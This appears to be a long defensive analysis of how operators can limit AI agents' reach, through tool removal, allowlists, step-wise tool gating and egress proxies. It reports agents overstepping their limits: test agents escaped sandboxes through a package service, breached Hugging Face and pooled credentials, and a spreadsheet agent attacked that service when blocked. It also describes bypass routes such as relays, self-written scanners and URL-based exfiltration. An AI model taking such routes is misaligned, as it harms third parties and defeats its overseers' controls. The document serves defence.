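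All these numbers are invented, and the assumption that the routes are independent is doubtful. An agent that is willing to try one route is probably willing to try others. In the extreme case, the agent would get through by any open route on one task in five and would stop when refused on the other four. The chance of a bypass is then 20% whether five routes are open or two, so closing three gains nothing, even if the agent puts no extra effort into the remaining two.

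For a determined intruder, Jha and colleagues use a different calculation, in which the intruder always chooses the move most likely to lead to success. Closing weaker routes doesn't hinder such an intruder while the best one is open. How closely an agent resembles this intruder is an empirical question, but on any of these assumptions the chance of success falls to zero once no route is left. Closing the last route is therefore worth much more effort than closing the first, and an operator who can't close it may gain little from closing the others.

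### Borrowed authority

Some routes are easy to miss because a program that the agent is allowed to use does the forbidden part. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example, which Hardy calls a nearly true story, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in a system directory so that it could record statistics about its use. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

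Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with authority from two sources, the user and the company, and could not keep them apart. He finds fault with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but sending output elsewhere is useful. It could refuse to write in the directory that held the billing file, but some people had legitimate reasons to write there. It could block the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to add each new one to a list of blocked files.

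Hardy's solution is to replace file names with capabilities. A capability, in this older sense of the word, is a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The user would have had no capability for the billing file and so could not have passed one to the compiler. Hardy's employer sold an operating system built on this idea, but his diagnosis of the problem does not depend on that product.

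A list of the tools an agent may use doesn't show everything the agent can bring about. Karp (2026), in a mailing-list discussion, calls the first permission and the second authority. If someone may call a service, and the service updates a database in response, that person has permission to call the service and authority to make the update. An assessment of an agent's reach therefore has to include its authority. For example, a web archive that fetches live pages on request adds its own access to the agent's. This can happen even when the archive is working as intended, since fetching pages for strangers may be its purpose.

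Iyer and Babu describe language-model agents as confused deputies, because a hostile web page or email can trick an agent into misusing its user's tools. When an agent bypasses an access control, it is more often like the user in Hardy's example, and the permitted service is the deputy.

A well-written service may hold a powerful credential and still answer only narrow questions, so not every service lends out all its access. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, criticise analyses that consider only who has access to what. They argue that such analyses had led people to "prove" that capability systems could not enforce some basic policies, such as taking access back. An operator therefore has to know how each service behaves as well as what it connects to. This is demanding, and even a formal definition of safety from confused-deputy attacks came long after Hardy's story. Rajani, Garg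 and Rezk present theirs as the first, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents also used a permitted service to get out of their sandboxes in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company was testing how well an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off the cyber safeguards it uses for customers. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could contact an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI provided this service partly so that the sandboxes would not have to contact public package sites.

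The service had flaws that OpenAI did not know about. On 8 July, agents used one of these flaws to get onto the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems while looking for answers to their test tasks. They ran code on 41 of the company's server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

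Suppose someone at OpenAI had mapped the agents' reach in April by listing every known rule. The map would have shown the package service taking a request and returning a package, and it would have placed the public internet out of reach. Every rule on it would have been correct, but the map would still have been wrong about the agents' reach because it lacked a rule its author could not have known.

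Agents had already reached the internet through the same service on 26 May, and an OpenAI team noticed some disallowed internet access around that time. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of a copy of the service. It took that copy offline, blocked the functions known to be vulnerable and limited what agents could ask of the service. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents got out through a separate flaw. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about but kept the service, which is the same mistake as removing tools 1 and 3. After the incident it removed the service from that research environment.

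The agents in this case were taking a hacking test, but an agent with an ordinary task may also attack a package service, though the statistics agent probably wouldn't look for unknown flaws in one most of the time. The first attempt that OpenAI describes, on 8 May, came from an agent that had a spreadsheet to complete, a task about as ordinary as compiling health statistics. The agent could not open the files that the task referred to, so it tried to compromise the package service. The attempt failed.

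The incident also shows why mapping each agent's reach separately can be misleading. The agents worked on independent tasks, but they exchanged credentials and discoveries through a channel that nobody had intended for that purpose. Agents that pool what they hold can reach more than the total of what each could reach alone. OpenAI similarly warns that agents can combine flaws, credentials and permissions into paths that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately".

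The agents apparently looked for other ways to finish a task mostly when the intended way did not work. No model had ever correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their improvised channel. This compares hard tasks with easy ones, so it does not show how much effort agents would shift to other methods if an operator removed a tool.

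### Known routes and unknown ones

A map of what an agent can reach covers only the routes that somebody knows about. Jha and colleagues prove that their graphs include every possible attack, but only within the model of the network that they started from. These graphs grow quickly. When they added two computers, four kinds of attack and a few other details to their small example, the model was still modest, but its graph had 5,948 points and 68,364 connections. Agents are harder to model because they in effect write many new programs as they go, so there is no fixed program to analyse, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out. A command line alone adds more rules to the model than anyone could list, since an agent can use it to write substitutes for programs that the operator has removed.

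The second premise is therefore only partly true. Operators can identify many dangerous combinations beforehand, but they cannot know that they have found them all. Adding a rule, like adding a tool, can enlarge reach but never reduce it, so the reach calculated from the known rules is a minimum. If a correct map shows that the agent can reach the blocked resource, the operator knows that the planned removals are not enough. If the map shows no route to the resource, the operator knows only that the known routes are closed.

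An operator can partly compensate by drawing a more pessimistic map that treats every permitted service as if the agent controlled it. Anything the service can contact counts as within the agent's reach. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026), written after the Hugging Face incident, recommends a version of this because an allowlist entry can give the agent the connections of the service behind it. GitLab sells software development tools and has an interest in the subject, but the point is sound. Such a map would have put the internet one step from OpenAI's agents even if no one had known of a flaw. It would also have shown the benefit of limiting the package service's own connections to the few sites it needed.

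However, a pessimistic map soon puts nearly everything within reach. The statistics agent's search tool depends on a company connected to the whole web, and few operators would give up search just because the agent might take over that company. Somebody has to judge which services an agent could plausibly subvert, and the events of July suggest that such judgements can go out of date quickly.

Maps also go out of date through routine changes. Hardy's compiler was correct when it was written, but it became dangerous when the company gave it permission to write in the system directory. An operator may catch such a change by updating the map whenever an agent gains a tool or a service it uses gains a credential.

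A map's reliability depends mostly on the tools it covers. If the statistics agent had only a search function and a fetcher limited to twenty named sites, its operator could write out nearly all the rules in an afternoon and could conclude with some confidence that the portal was out of reach. If the agent had a command line, a package installer and an open internet connection, the operator could still use the map to show that a proposed removal was pointless, but not that it was enough to keep the agent out of the portal.

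## Removing tools

An operator can remove a tool that would help an agent reach a blocked resource. The third premise, that this closes the route, is true only if the agent has no other way to get what the tool provided. Whether it has another way depends heavily on the kind of tool.

### Five kinds of tool

A proxy forwards an agent's requests, so a website receives the proxy's network address instead of the agent's. Companies use proxies to filter and record their staff's browsing, and developers use them to check how a site looks from another country. An agent could use a proxy to get round controls that depend on where a request comes from, such as a network block or a limit on requests per address. An intercepting proxy also lets its user change messages before they reach a website. Developers use such proxies to find faults in their own software, but *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026),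 a study of agents in healthcare, notes that a logged-in user can also use one to get past checks that run only on the user's side.

A web archive that fetches live pages on request works much like a proxy. An agent with a page fetcher can therefore use one as a relay even after the operator deletes its proxy software, unless the operator also limits which sites the fetcher can reach.

A network scanner tries many addresses and lists the machines and services that answer. Administrators use scanners to find forgotten servers and to check their own firewalls. A scanner threatens resources that are safe mainly because outsiders don't know where they are, such as an unadvertised test server with a copy of the main site's data, but scanning doesn't get anyone through a login.

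Guessing utilities try long lists of possible addresses or passwords. Security staff use them to find exposed pages and weak passwords before an intruder does. At ten tries a second, a program can try every four-digit code in under 17 minutes, but it would need billions of years to try every password of twelve letters and digits. These utilities are therefore a threat mainly where the owner's access control is weak.

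A package installer, which programmers use constantly, downloads programs from public collections and sets them up. It does not bypass access controls by itself, but it can supply the agent with proxies, scanners and guessing utilities. It also needs a network connection, which the agent may be able to use as a way out, as happened with OpenAI's package service.

The command line lets an agent run any program on the machine, including one it has just written. Agents use it to sort tables, convert files and test code. It threatens almost every kind of control because it can do the same things as so many other tools.

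The research office loses nothing by removing the scanner and the password guesser, because the statistics agent has no use for them. The agent needs the installer occasionally and the command line every day, so removing either would interfere with its work.

### Four depths of removal

An operator who claims to have removed a tool may have done any of four things.

| Depth of removal | What the operator does | What stays open |
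|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Leaves the tool off the list that the model sees | The harness may still run a call that names the tool |
| Refused | Makes the harness reject every call to the tool | The agent may start the same program from the command line |
| Absent | Deletes the program from the machine | The agent may install or download it again |
| Impossible to reinstall | Also closes the ways of bringing programs in | The agent may write its own version |

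Hiding a tool reduces its use, since a model seldom tries to call a tool it hasn't seen. But the model may get the tool's name from an earlier step or from documentation. Iyer and Babu propose a system that hides risky tools until a task needs them, and they state that its guarantee depends on the harness letting the model call only the tools on the visible list.

A harness can block an agent's calls to a tool without blocking the program that the tool runs. If the harness rejects calls to a scanning tool but the scanner remains installed, an agent with a command line can start the scanner there, and the harness receives only a call to a tool that it permits. An agent can also get round a restriction through a sub-agent that has tools the main agent lacks. Surapani and colleagues therefore list delegation as a separate level of least privilege, where the operator must prevent a sub-agent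 from receiving more authority than its subtask requires.

Deleting the program stops the agent from running it at the command line until the agent gets another copy. Removing the installer helps, but because a program is a file, the agent may still be able to save one with its page fetcher or copy one from a shared folder. To make reinstallation impossible, the operator has to control everything that can put a runnable file on the machine.

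### Agents that can write code

An agent that cannot install anything may still be able to write the tools it needs. A simple scanner is a loop that tries one connection after another and records which succeed, and a guessing utility is a similar loop over addresses or passwords. Common programming languages include everything needed to write both. In the reach calculation, one rule has the command line as its input and a scanner as its output, so deleting the installed scanner does not change the agent's reach.

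The operator could delete the programming languages too, but most command lines have a scripting language built in, and the statistics agent needs some way to run calculations.

Writing a program on its own machine cannot give an agent a second network address, a colleague's password or a path through a firewall that someone else runs. For example, the agent can write the relaying software for a proxy in a few lines, but it also needs a machine elsewhere to run that software on.

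Removing connections and credentials is therefore much more effective than removing utilities. When OpenAI removed the package service after the Hugging Face incident, its agents lost a connection to another machine, which they could not replace by writing code. If OpenAI had instead deleted a downloading program and left the connection open, a capable agent could have written another downloader.

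An operator can also remove the command line and provide narrow substitutes. The statistics agent could have one tool that adds up columns and another that converts a few named file formats. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports that 8 of 35 developers of agent products had limited which tools their agents could use and how. One described the agent's tools as "very specific", and another had replaced an adaptable agent with a predefined workflow. The substitutes must actually be narrow. Some calculators run whatever code the agent types in, which in effect gives it back the command line. For agents whose job is programming, there may be no adequate substitute.

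If the command line has to stay, removing ready-made utilities still has some value.

Removing tools should prevent some accidental bypasses. An agent that treats a refusal like a timeout may try its next option, and if that option is a proxy, the agent gets past a network block without much deliberation. If the proxy has been removed, building a relay to replace it takes several deliberate steps.

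Removing a tool also delays an agent, which helps if the operator limits the agent's time or number of steps, or has someone watching who can intervene. The delay helps less when agents share their work, as OpenAI's did in July, because only one of them has to write a replacement.

Removing tools also makes the records easier to interpret. On a machine with a scanner installed for maintenance, a scan at night may be routine. If the machine has no scanner and an agent writes one, a reviewer has much less doubt about what happened. This assumes the operator logs the code the agent runs as well as the names of the tools it calls.

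Finally, a weaker model may fail to write a working replacement for a removed tool. That protection disappears when the operator switches to a better model, even if nobody changes the tools. Operators should check after each model upgrade whether the removal still has any effect.

These benefits are plausible, but the case for them rests on reasoning and scattered incidents, not on a comparison of the same agents with and without the utilities. The benefits also shrink as agents get better at programming. Deleting a scanner will barely hinder a capable agent that has a command line, an open connection and a strong tendency to persist.

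### Denylists and allowlists

An operator can restrict an agent's tools with a denylist, which blocks the tools it names and permits the rest, or an allowlist, which permits only the tools it names. Either list can produce the same result if the operator has a complete inventory of tools. If somebody forgets a tool or a supplier adds a new one, a denylist permits it while an allowlist blocks it.

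Inventories of an agent's tools are often incomplete. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that finds an agent's tools and then controls their use. It reads the agent's source code and runs the agent to confirm each tool it finds. Across 500 test agents, it found 99.7% of the tools. In another test, 5 of an agent's 20 tools were hidden from the results of the code search, to imitate outdated or partial code. A language model then suggested what other tools the agent might have, but this further search recovered only about a fifth of the hidden tools. It recovered about three quarters when the researchers supplied a list of names to check, but someone writing a denylist can't count on knowing which names to look for.

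*Why Trust Your Agent?* recommends an allowlist, in which the operator selects tools explicitly for the agent's objectives instead of giving it blanket access. The main drawback is that someone has to work out what the agent needs. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) warns that policies of this kind have to be comprehensive and that errors in them can break functions as well as create vulnerabilities. However, omissions from an allowlist tend to be easier to notice than omissions from a denylist, because the statistics agent's task fails if it lacks a tool it needs, whereas nothing visibly fails if a denylist omits a proxy.

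An allowlist is a better default than a denylist, but if it includes an unrestricted command line, that single entry permits thousands of programs. Adding a denylist of program names doesn't solve this, because the agent can run a blocked program under a new name or write its own. A denylist can still stop casual use, which may be the most an operator can expect when nobody can list everything a programming agent will need.

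### Removing tools during a task

An allowlist for a whole task has to include every tool that any step needs, so an agent may have access to a dangerous tool for hours when it needs it for only a minute. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends giving the agent only the tools for its current step. In the paper's example, an agent calculates a cost and then emails the result. During the calculation it has a calculator but no email tool, so nothing it reads at that stage can trick it into sending an email.

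Del Rosario and colleagues combine this with a fixed plan in their guide, which reports no measurements. One component plans all the steps before the agent reads anything from outside, and another carries them out. They intend the fixed plan as a defence against hostile text, but it would also suit access controls, since the agent could not add a step after a refusal. They then recommend letting the agent revise its plan after a failure, for instance by trying an alternative tool. That is sensible when a tool has broken, but after a refusal it may be how a bypass begins. If the harness can distinguish refusals from other failures, an operator could allow a new plan after a timeout and end the task after a refusal.

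*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) observes that most work on least privilege for agents enforces it outside the model. Three systems from 2026 do this step by step, and all three have test results.

**AgenTRIM.** By default, Betser and colleagues label tools that only read as low risk and tools that change something as high risk. At each step the model proposes one or more tool calls, and the system decides which tools to leave available:

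- If every proposed tool is low risk, the agent keeps all its low-risk tools.
- If every proposed tool is high risk, it keeps only the ones it proposed.
- If the proposal mixes the two, it keeps the low-risk tools, and the high-risk calls have to wait.

A second language model then judges each remaining high-risk call, using a short summary of the task's progress but none of the agent's reasoning. If it rejects a call, the system blocks it and records the rejection so that the agent won't keep requesting it. After each step, the system updates the summary from the original request, the calls made and their results.

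A high-risk tool that the agent proposes on its own therefore stays available, and only the judge can stop the call. AgenTRIM works partly by removing tools and partly by having the judge check calls. When Betser and colleagues removed the judge, more attacks succeeded.

They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. AgentDojo gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging software. It also has 629 versions of these tasks in which an attacker has planted an instruction in something the agent reads, such as a file or web page. Attack success is the share of those versions in which the agent does what the attacker wants.

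With GPT-4o, AgenTRIM cut attack success from 24.3% to 2.3% and raised task success when there was no attack from 71.1% to 77.1%. The rise in task success probably came from AgenTRIM's progress summaries rather than from removing tools. Agents in the benchmark often got stuck calling the same tool repeatedly, which the summaries address directly, and task success fell considerably without them.

AgentDojo's own tool filter gives a better idea of what removal achieves by itself, because it only narrows the list of tools at the start. It cut attack success to 4.6%, achieving most of the reduction that AgenTRIM did, but task success fell to 62.8%. AgenTRIM takes about 1.85 times as long as the unprotected agent and costs about twice as much to run.

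**Risk-aware causal gating.** Iyer and Babu's system needs more preparation. For each tool, somebody writes down what facts it requires, what facts it produces, how risky it is and what authorization it needs. The system then searches for a series of tools that leads from the current facts to the goal, and picks the one with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

Low-risk tools add 0 to the total risk, medium-risk tools add 1 and high-risk tools add 4. The operator sets λ, which controls how strongly the system avoids risk and is 2 by default. At that setting, a single high-risk step scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, whereas four low-risk steps score 4 + 2 × 0 = 4, so the system chooses the longer series.

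One system shows the agent only the tools for its next step, and withholds medium- and high-risk tools until their authorization is in place. Suppose a user asks an agent to reply to Dana's email about a budget. The agent searches for the email, reads it and writes a draft, but it gets the sending tool only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If authorization is missing, the system offers a tool that can establish it. If there is no such tool, the system stops and asks for help.

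Iyer and Babu built a benchmark, RiskGate, with 100 simulated tools for email, calendars and files. They first tested a scripted agent that obeys every planted instruction it can. Every attack succeeded when all the tools were visible, and none succeeded with gating. Task success was 100% in both cases. When they lowered λ to 0.5, the system chose risky shortcuts that it could not authorize and then stopped, so task success fell to 89%.

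They then ran seven language models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B, to compare gating with a simpler filter that shows the next useful tool whatever its risk. The filter allowed 25% of attacks with every model, and gating allowed none.

These results are less impressive than they look, because no agent can call a tool that the harness won't run, and the 25% is the share of tasks that Iyer and Babu built with a risky shortcut. They also made the models choose a tool wherever the interface allowed it, which may explain why such different models scored identically. In the most informative test, a planted instruction could forge the authorization, so gating failed and attack success returned to 25%. Iyer and Babu are clear about this limitation, and they name the lack of a test on an independent benchmark such as AgentDojo as their most important gap.

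*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts tools into five tiers: read-only, write, execute, network and destructive. The agent starts with all of them. Each tool comes with a digital token that expires after ten minutes or fifty uses. When the system detects an attack or an unsafe call, it removes the highest remaining tier, so the agent loses destructive tools first, then network tools, and eventually everything except reading. After five safe actions in a row, the agent gets one tier back.

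The order of the tiers is a problem for access controls. After two removals, the agent has lost its network tools but can still run code. If its machine has an open connection, the agent could write code that does the same things as the network tools.

Lin and colleagues tested SafeHarness on 200 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark of safety-critical tasks, using DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without its extended reasoning mode. In a simple single-agent harness without extended reasoning, SafeHarness reduced the attack success rate from 49.2% to 26.4%. The share of tasks with a meaningful response barely changed there, but it fell from 86.5% to 77.9% in a harness where a second agent reviewed each action. SafeHarness also filters what the agent reads, checks each call and can undo changes. Lin and colleagues don't report testing the tiers alone, so it's unclear from these figures how much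 removing tools contributed.

The table gives the main results before and after each measure. For causal gating, "before" means the simpler filter, and task success covers only tasks that need a risky tool. For SafeHarness, task success is the share of tasks that got a meaningful response.

| Measure | Benchmark | Model | Attack success | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's tool filter | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 24.3% → 4.6% | 71.1% → 62.8% |
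| AgenTRIM | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 24.3% → 2.3% | 71.1% → 77.1% |
| AgenTRIM | AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 35.9% → 2.9% | 67.4% → 66.0% |
| AgenTRIM | AgentDojo | Llama 3.3 70B | 49.2% → 4.3% | 70.1% → 72.2% |
| Causal gating | RiskGate | Seven models | 25% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| SafeHarness, single agent | Agent-SafetyBench | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.2% → 26.4% | 95.3% → 94.3% |
| SafeHarness, single agent | Agent-SafetyBench | DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 56.2% → 32.3% | 95.7% → 95.4% |

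The three systems can't be ranked because their benchmarks are too different. Attack success rate is also a crude measure, since it counts trivial and disastrous failures equally. In a small pilot study, *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* compared two agents that both had a 20% attack success rate and found that their scores for actual damage differed by a factor of 89.

### From misled agents to persistent ones

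These tests mostly concern agents that someone has misled. An agent that looks for its own way round a refusal differs in several ways, most of which make removing tools less effective.

An attacker's planted instruction usually needs a particular tool, such as one that sends money, and the attack fails if that tool is missing. But an agent trying to get the last two tables from a data portal doesn't depend on a particular tool, and can try another when one is missing.

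The attacker's tool is also often unnecessary for the user's task, so the system can withhold it with little effect on the task. But a bypass often uses the same tools as the legitimate work. The statistics agent needs its page fetcher for the first eight years of data, and could also use it to reach the portal through a relay. AgenTRIM's default labels would leave the fetcher available throughout any low-risk step, and causal gating never withholds a low-risk tool for lack of authorization.

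AgenTRIM's results show this weakness. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used the same planted instruction, which only told the agent to visit a website. Betser and colleagues put it into 21 messaging tasks, and it worked about half the time. In each run, attacks succeeded in only three to five of the roughly 600 other cases.

Judges may also help less when an agent gets round access controls to do its user's task. In doubtful cases, SafeHarness uses a model to judge whether a tool call came from the user's legitimate intent or from planted instructions, and allows it if the intent was legitimate. An agent that borrows an access token to fetch statistics for its user is serving the user's intent, so its call could pass. AgenTRIM's judge might well approve the call too, because it would fit the task's progress so far.

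The tests also provide little evidence about agents that can replace missing tools. RiskGate has email, calendar and file tools but no command line. SafeHarness's tests included a tool for running commands but simulated its output, so a program the agent wrote would not actually have run. Lin and colleagues leave agents that write and run their own code to future work. For such agents, they suggest controls on the sandbox's files and network.

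SafeHarness does provide some evidence about agents that nobody has attacked, because Lin and colleagues also ran the tasks without planted instructions. Without extended reasoning, the unprotected single agent still acted unsafely in 47.7% of the tasks where it got far enough to be judged, and SafeHarness reduced this to 31.8%. With extended reasoning, SafeHarness reduced the rate from 49.2% to 37.8%, but adding only a safety policy to the prompt did almost as well, at 38.7%. However, the right response in most of the benchmark's tasks is to refuse the user's request, so the unsafe behaviour was often obedience to a bad request rather than persistence after being denied access.

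The mechanical part of the result does carry over. If the harness doesn't run a tool and the agent can't get the same function elsewhere, the agent can't use that function, whatever its reasons for wanting it.

Operators could adapt these systems by changing which tools are labelled high risk. Betser and colleagues suggest this label for retrieval tools where the information is sensitive, and an operator worried about bypasses could apply it to the page fetcher. A judge would then review each fetch, and its summary, which draws on earlier results, might show that the portal had already refused access. But as Betser and colleagues labelled more tools high risk, task success fell steadily along with attack success. Adding the page fetcher would reduce task success substantially, because a research agent uses it at almost every step.

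## Restricting the tools that remain

If an operator needs a tool, they can restrict what the agent can do with it instead of removing it. Premise 3 assumes that this also closes routes around access controls. Whether it does depends on which parts of a call are checked, because the agent still controls the rest.

### Six kinds of restriction

| Restriction | What enforces it | What the agent can still vary |
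|---|---|---|
| Permitted arguments | The harness or the tool's server | Any argument without a limit |
| Permitted destinations | The tool's server or an egress control | What it asks of a permitted site |
| Read-only use | The database, the file system or an egress control | What it reads and what its requests contain |
| Addresses already seen | The tool's server | Which of those addresses it opens |
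| Scoped, short-lived credentials | The service that accepts them | Anything within the credential's scope |
| Network rules for a named program | An egress control that identifies the program | What it tells that program to do |

Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a guide for developers who build agents on Claude, describes several limits on arguments. A developer can cap the number of pages the tool fetches and the amount of text it returns, and can restrict the domains it may contact. The developer sets these limits outside the conversation, and the model controls only the web address, which can be at most 250 characters long. Several Claude models got round this kind of length limit in the cases Anthropic reviewed in October.

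A cap on fetches can't stop a bypass that takes only one request, but it limits the harm an agent can do by sending repeated requests. At 20 fetches per task, agents would have needed 10,000 tasks to send the 200,000 requests that reached the US Department of Education in June. The tool has no cap unless the developer sets one.

The effect of a list of allowed sites depends on how the software interprets it. When a developer allows a domain in Anthropic's fetch tool, the tool automatically allows its subdomains too. If the research office allows a health institute's domain, and the institute keeps a test server under that domain, the statistics agent could open the test server. OpenAI's agents found their file on a test server in June. The tool accepts an allowlist or a denylist but not both, so the office can't allow the domain and block the test server. It has to list the exact name of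 the public site instead.

Redirects cause a similar problem. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that a link can start on a trusted site and immediately forward the visitor elsewhere, so a check on the first address can miss the real destination. An egress control that checks every new connection avoids this problem.

Read-only use is easiest to enforce in the system that holds the data. A database will refuse every change from an account without write permission, however the agent words its request. File systems can do the same. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three settings for the folders that its desktop agent can use: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. Such restrictions prevent damage, but they don't keep data secret. An owner who blocks an agent from a report or a table usually wants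 to stop the agent from reading it.

Credentials can be narrow in scope, short-lived or hidden from the agent. In the same desktop product, the user's credentials stay on the user's computer, outside the environment where the agent's code runs. That environment gets a single-session token with reduced rights. If the token expires or becomes invalid, the user's own login still works. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, documents a fetch tool that attaches credentials to requests itself and drops them if a site redirects to another host.

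Hiding a key prevents the agent from copying it and using it elsewhere, but the agent can still do whatever the key permits. A visible key to one table may therefore be safer than a hidden key to the whole database. A short lifetime helps if somebody leaves a key in a file or one agent passes it to another, but it does little to limit the agent that holds the key, which can make many calls before even a ten-minute key expires. None of these measures covers credentials that the agent finds, such as the tokens that some websites give to every visitor's browser.

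### One request through an egress control

OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, refuses all outgoing connections unless the operator has allowed them. Suppose the research office runs the statistics agent in OpenShell, with no network rules yet, and the agent wants the two missing tables from a public archive. Its request would go as follows:

1. The page fetcher tries to contact the archive. The sandbox's network leads only to a proxy, so a program that ignores its proxy settings still can't connect to anything else.
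2. The proxy identifies the destination and the program that opened the connection. It gets the program's location from the core of the operating system, not from the request.
3. The proxy looks for a rule that lists both the archive and the page fetcher. There isn't one, so it refuses the connection and logs the destination, the program and the reason.
4. Someone at the office reads the log and adds a rule that lets the page fetcher make read-only requests to the archive. The rule takes effect without a restart.
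5. The agent repeats its request. The proxy finds the rule, decrypts the traffic, sees that the request only asks for a file, and forwards it.
6. If the page fetcher then tries to submit a form to the archive, the proxy accepts the connection but refuses the request.

NVIDIA's *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy* demonstrates this sequence with GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. The first request fails but succeeds when repeated after the rule change, and an attempt to post to the site fails. The demonstration uses an ordinary download program instead of an agent, so it shows how the rules work but not how well they withstand an agent that keeps trying.

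NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* explains that the proxy allows a connection only if a single rule matches both the destination and the program. Removing tools doesn't stop an agent with a command line from writing a new scanner to replace a deleted one, but the new scanner can't connect to anything if no rule lists it.

NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* adds that the proxy takes a digital fingerprint of each program at first use and refuses the connection if the file later changes. The operator still has to choose the listed programs carefully, because a pattern that covers every program in the sandbox makes this part of the rule pointless. Listing a language interpreter can also weaken it, since the agent may be able to run its own code in the interpreter.

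The agent can't edit these rules from inside the sandbox. OpenShell fixes the rules on files and processes when it creates the sandbox, and the operator changes the network rules from outside. The agent can still influence the operator, because OpenShell shows the operator blocked requests for approval. Each approval loosens the rules for as long as the sandbox exists.

Some default settings are weaker than an operator might expect. When OpenShell inspects individual requests, by default it logs violations but still forwards the requests. NVIDIA recommends using this setting first to check that the rules are correct, then switching to enforcement. If the operator forgets to switch, OpenShell will keep recording bypasses without blocking them. The full example in NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* labels access to a package registry "read-only" but doesn't turn on enforcement, so by the documented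 default a write to that registry would go through.

If a rule doesn't say what kind of traffic to inspect, the proxy checks the destination and the program, then allows any traffic between them. If the machine lacks the operating-system feature that enforces file rules, OpenShell by default logs a warning and continues without them. An operator who knows about these settings can change them all.

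Even with the right settings, the office's new rule might let the agent reach the data portal. If the archive fetches live pages on request, the agent could get a page from the portal through a read-only request to the archive. The proxy would allow the request because both the program and the site are permitted. OpenShell can also limit the path and search terms in a web address, so the office could allow only the part of the archive that holds stored copies. This works only if stored copies and live pages have different addresses, which someone would have to check.

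### Addresses the agent has already seen

Anthropic's fetch tool also opens only web addresses that the user or a search has supplied, not ones that the model has made up. The rule exists because an agent can leak information through the web address it requests. The website receives the whole address and commonly records it. If hostile text tricks an agent into adding a user's email address to the end of a link and opening it, the site's owner can read the email address in those records.

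The rule also blocks some ways of bypassing access controls, although it wasn't written for that purpose. An agent that can't make up an address can't guess the location of an unadvertised page or try account numbers in sequence. It also can't write an address that would make a relay fetch the portal, though it may still open one that appears in its search results. The rule covers only this tool, so it adds little protection if the agent also has a command line with an open connection.

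In *Claude API*, a blog post on the tool's release, the software developer Willison (2025) judged that the ban on made-up addresses provides most of the protection. He also found a weakness. The tool accepts any address in the user's message as the user's own, but many applications paste text from strangers into that message. According to the documentation, the tool also accepts addresses in the results of tools that the developer's own software runs, though not those from Anthropic's code-running tools. An operator who adds a command line should therefore check whether the tool accepts addresses from its output.

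Willison thought a list of permitted domains was a much stronger measure, provided nobody could use any of the listed domains to get data out. He called that condition tricky, and a later case at Anthropic confirmed that it was.

In July 2026, *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) reported that Ayush Paul had found a gap in Anthropic's rule and used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer. The rule had also accepted links in pages that the tool had fetched, and Anthropic closed the gap by no longer accepting them. Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally.

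The fix makes research less convenient. If the statistics agent opens a page with links to ten yearly tables, it can no longer follow them and has to find each table through search or ask the user for the addresses. The original permission probably seemed harmless because following links is a normal part of reading the web.

OpenAI instead checks each address an agent tries to open against an index of the public web. A crawler, a program that visits pages and records their addresses, builds this index without access to users' conversations. If the exact address is in the index, the agent can open the page automatically. If it isn't, the system either tells the agent to try another website or warns the user and asks for a decision. OpenAI reasons that an address that was already public is much less likely to contain a particular user's secrets.

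According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the same mechanism covers page visits in its Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, its research agent. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls the index a significant improvement. The blog's author, who reported the original problem to OpenAI in 2023, warns that small leaks are still possible and that the protection works only in products whose developers use it.

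For access controls, though, the index is the wrong check, because a page can be public and still refuse automated visitors. The portal's tables could easily be in OpenAI's index, since anyone with a browser can open them, and the check would then not stop an agent that the portal has turned away. OpenAI's advice to try another website would also be a poor response to an owner's refusal, so an operator who adapts this mechanism should use a different message.

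### What an allowlist entry permits

A case involving Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, bore out Willison's warning. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the user's real one. The code can access only the folders the user has shared with it, and an allowlist limits what it can connect to. The list has to include Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use Claude, because Cowork can't function without it.

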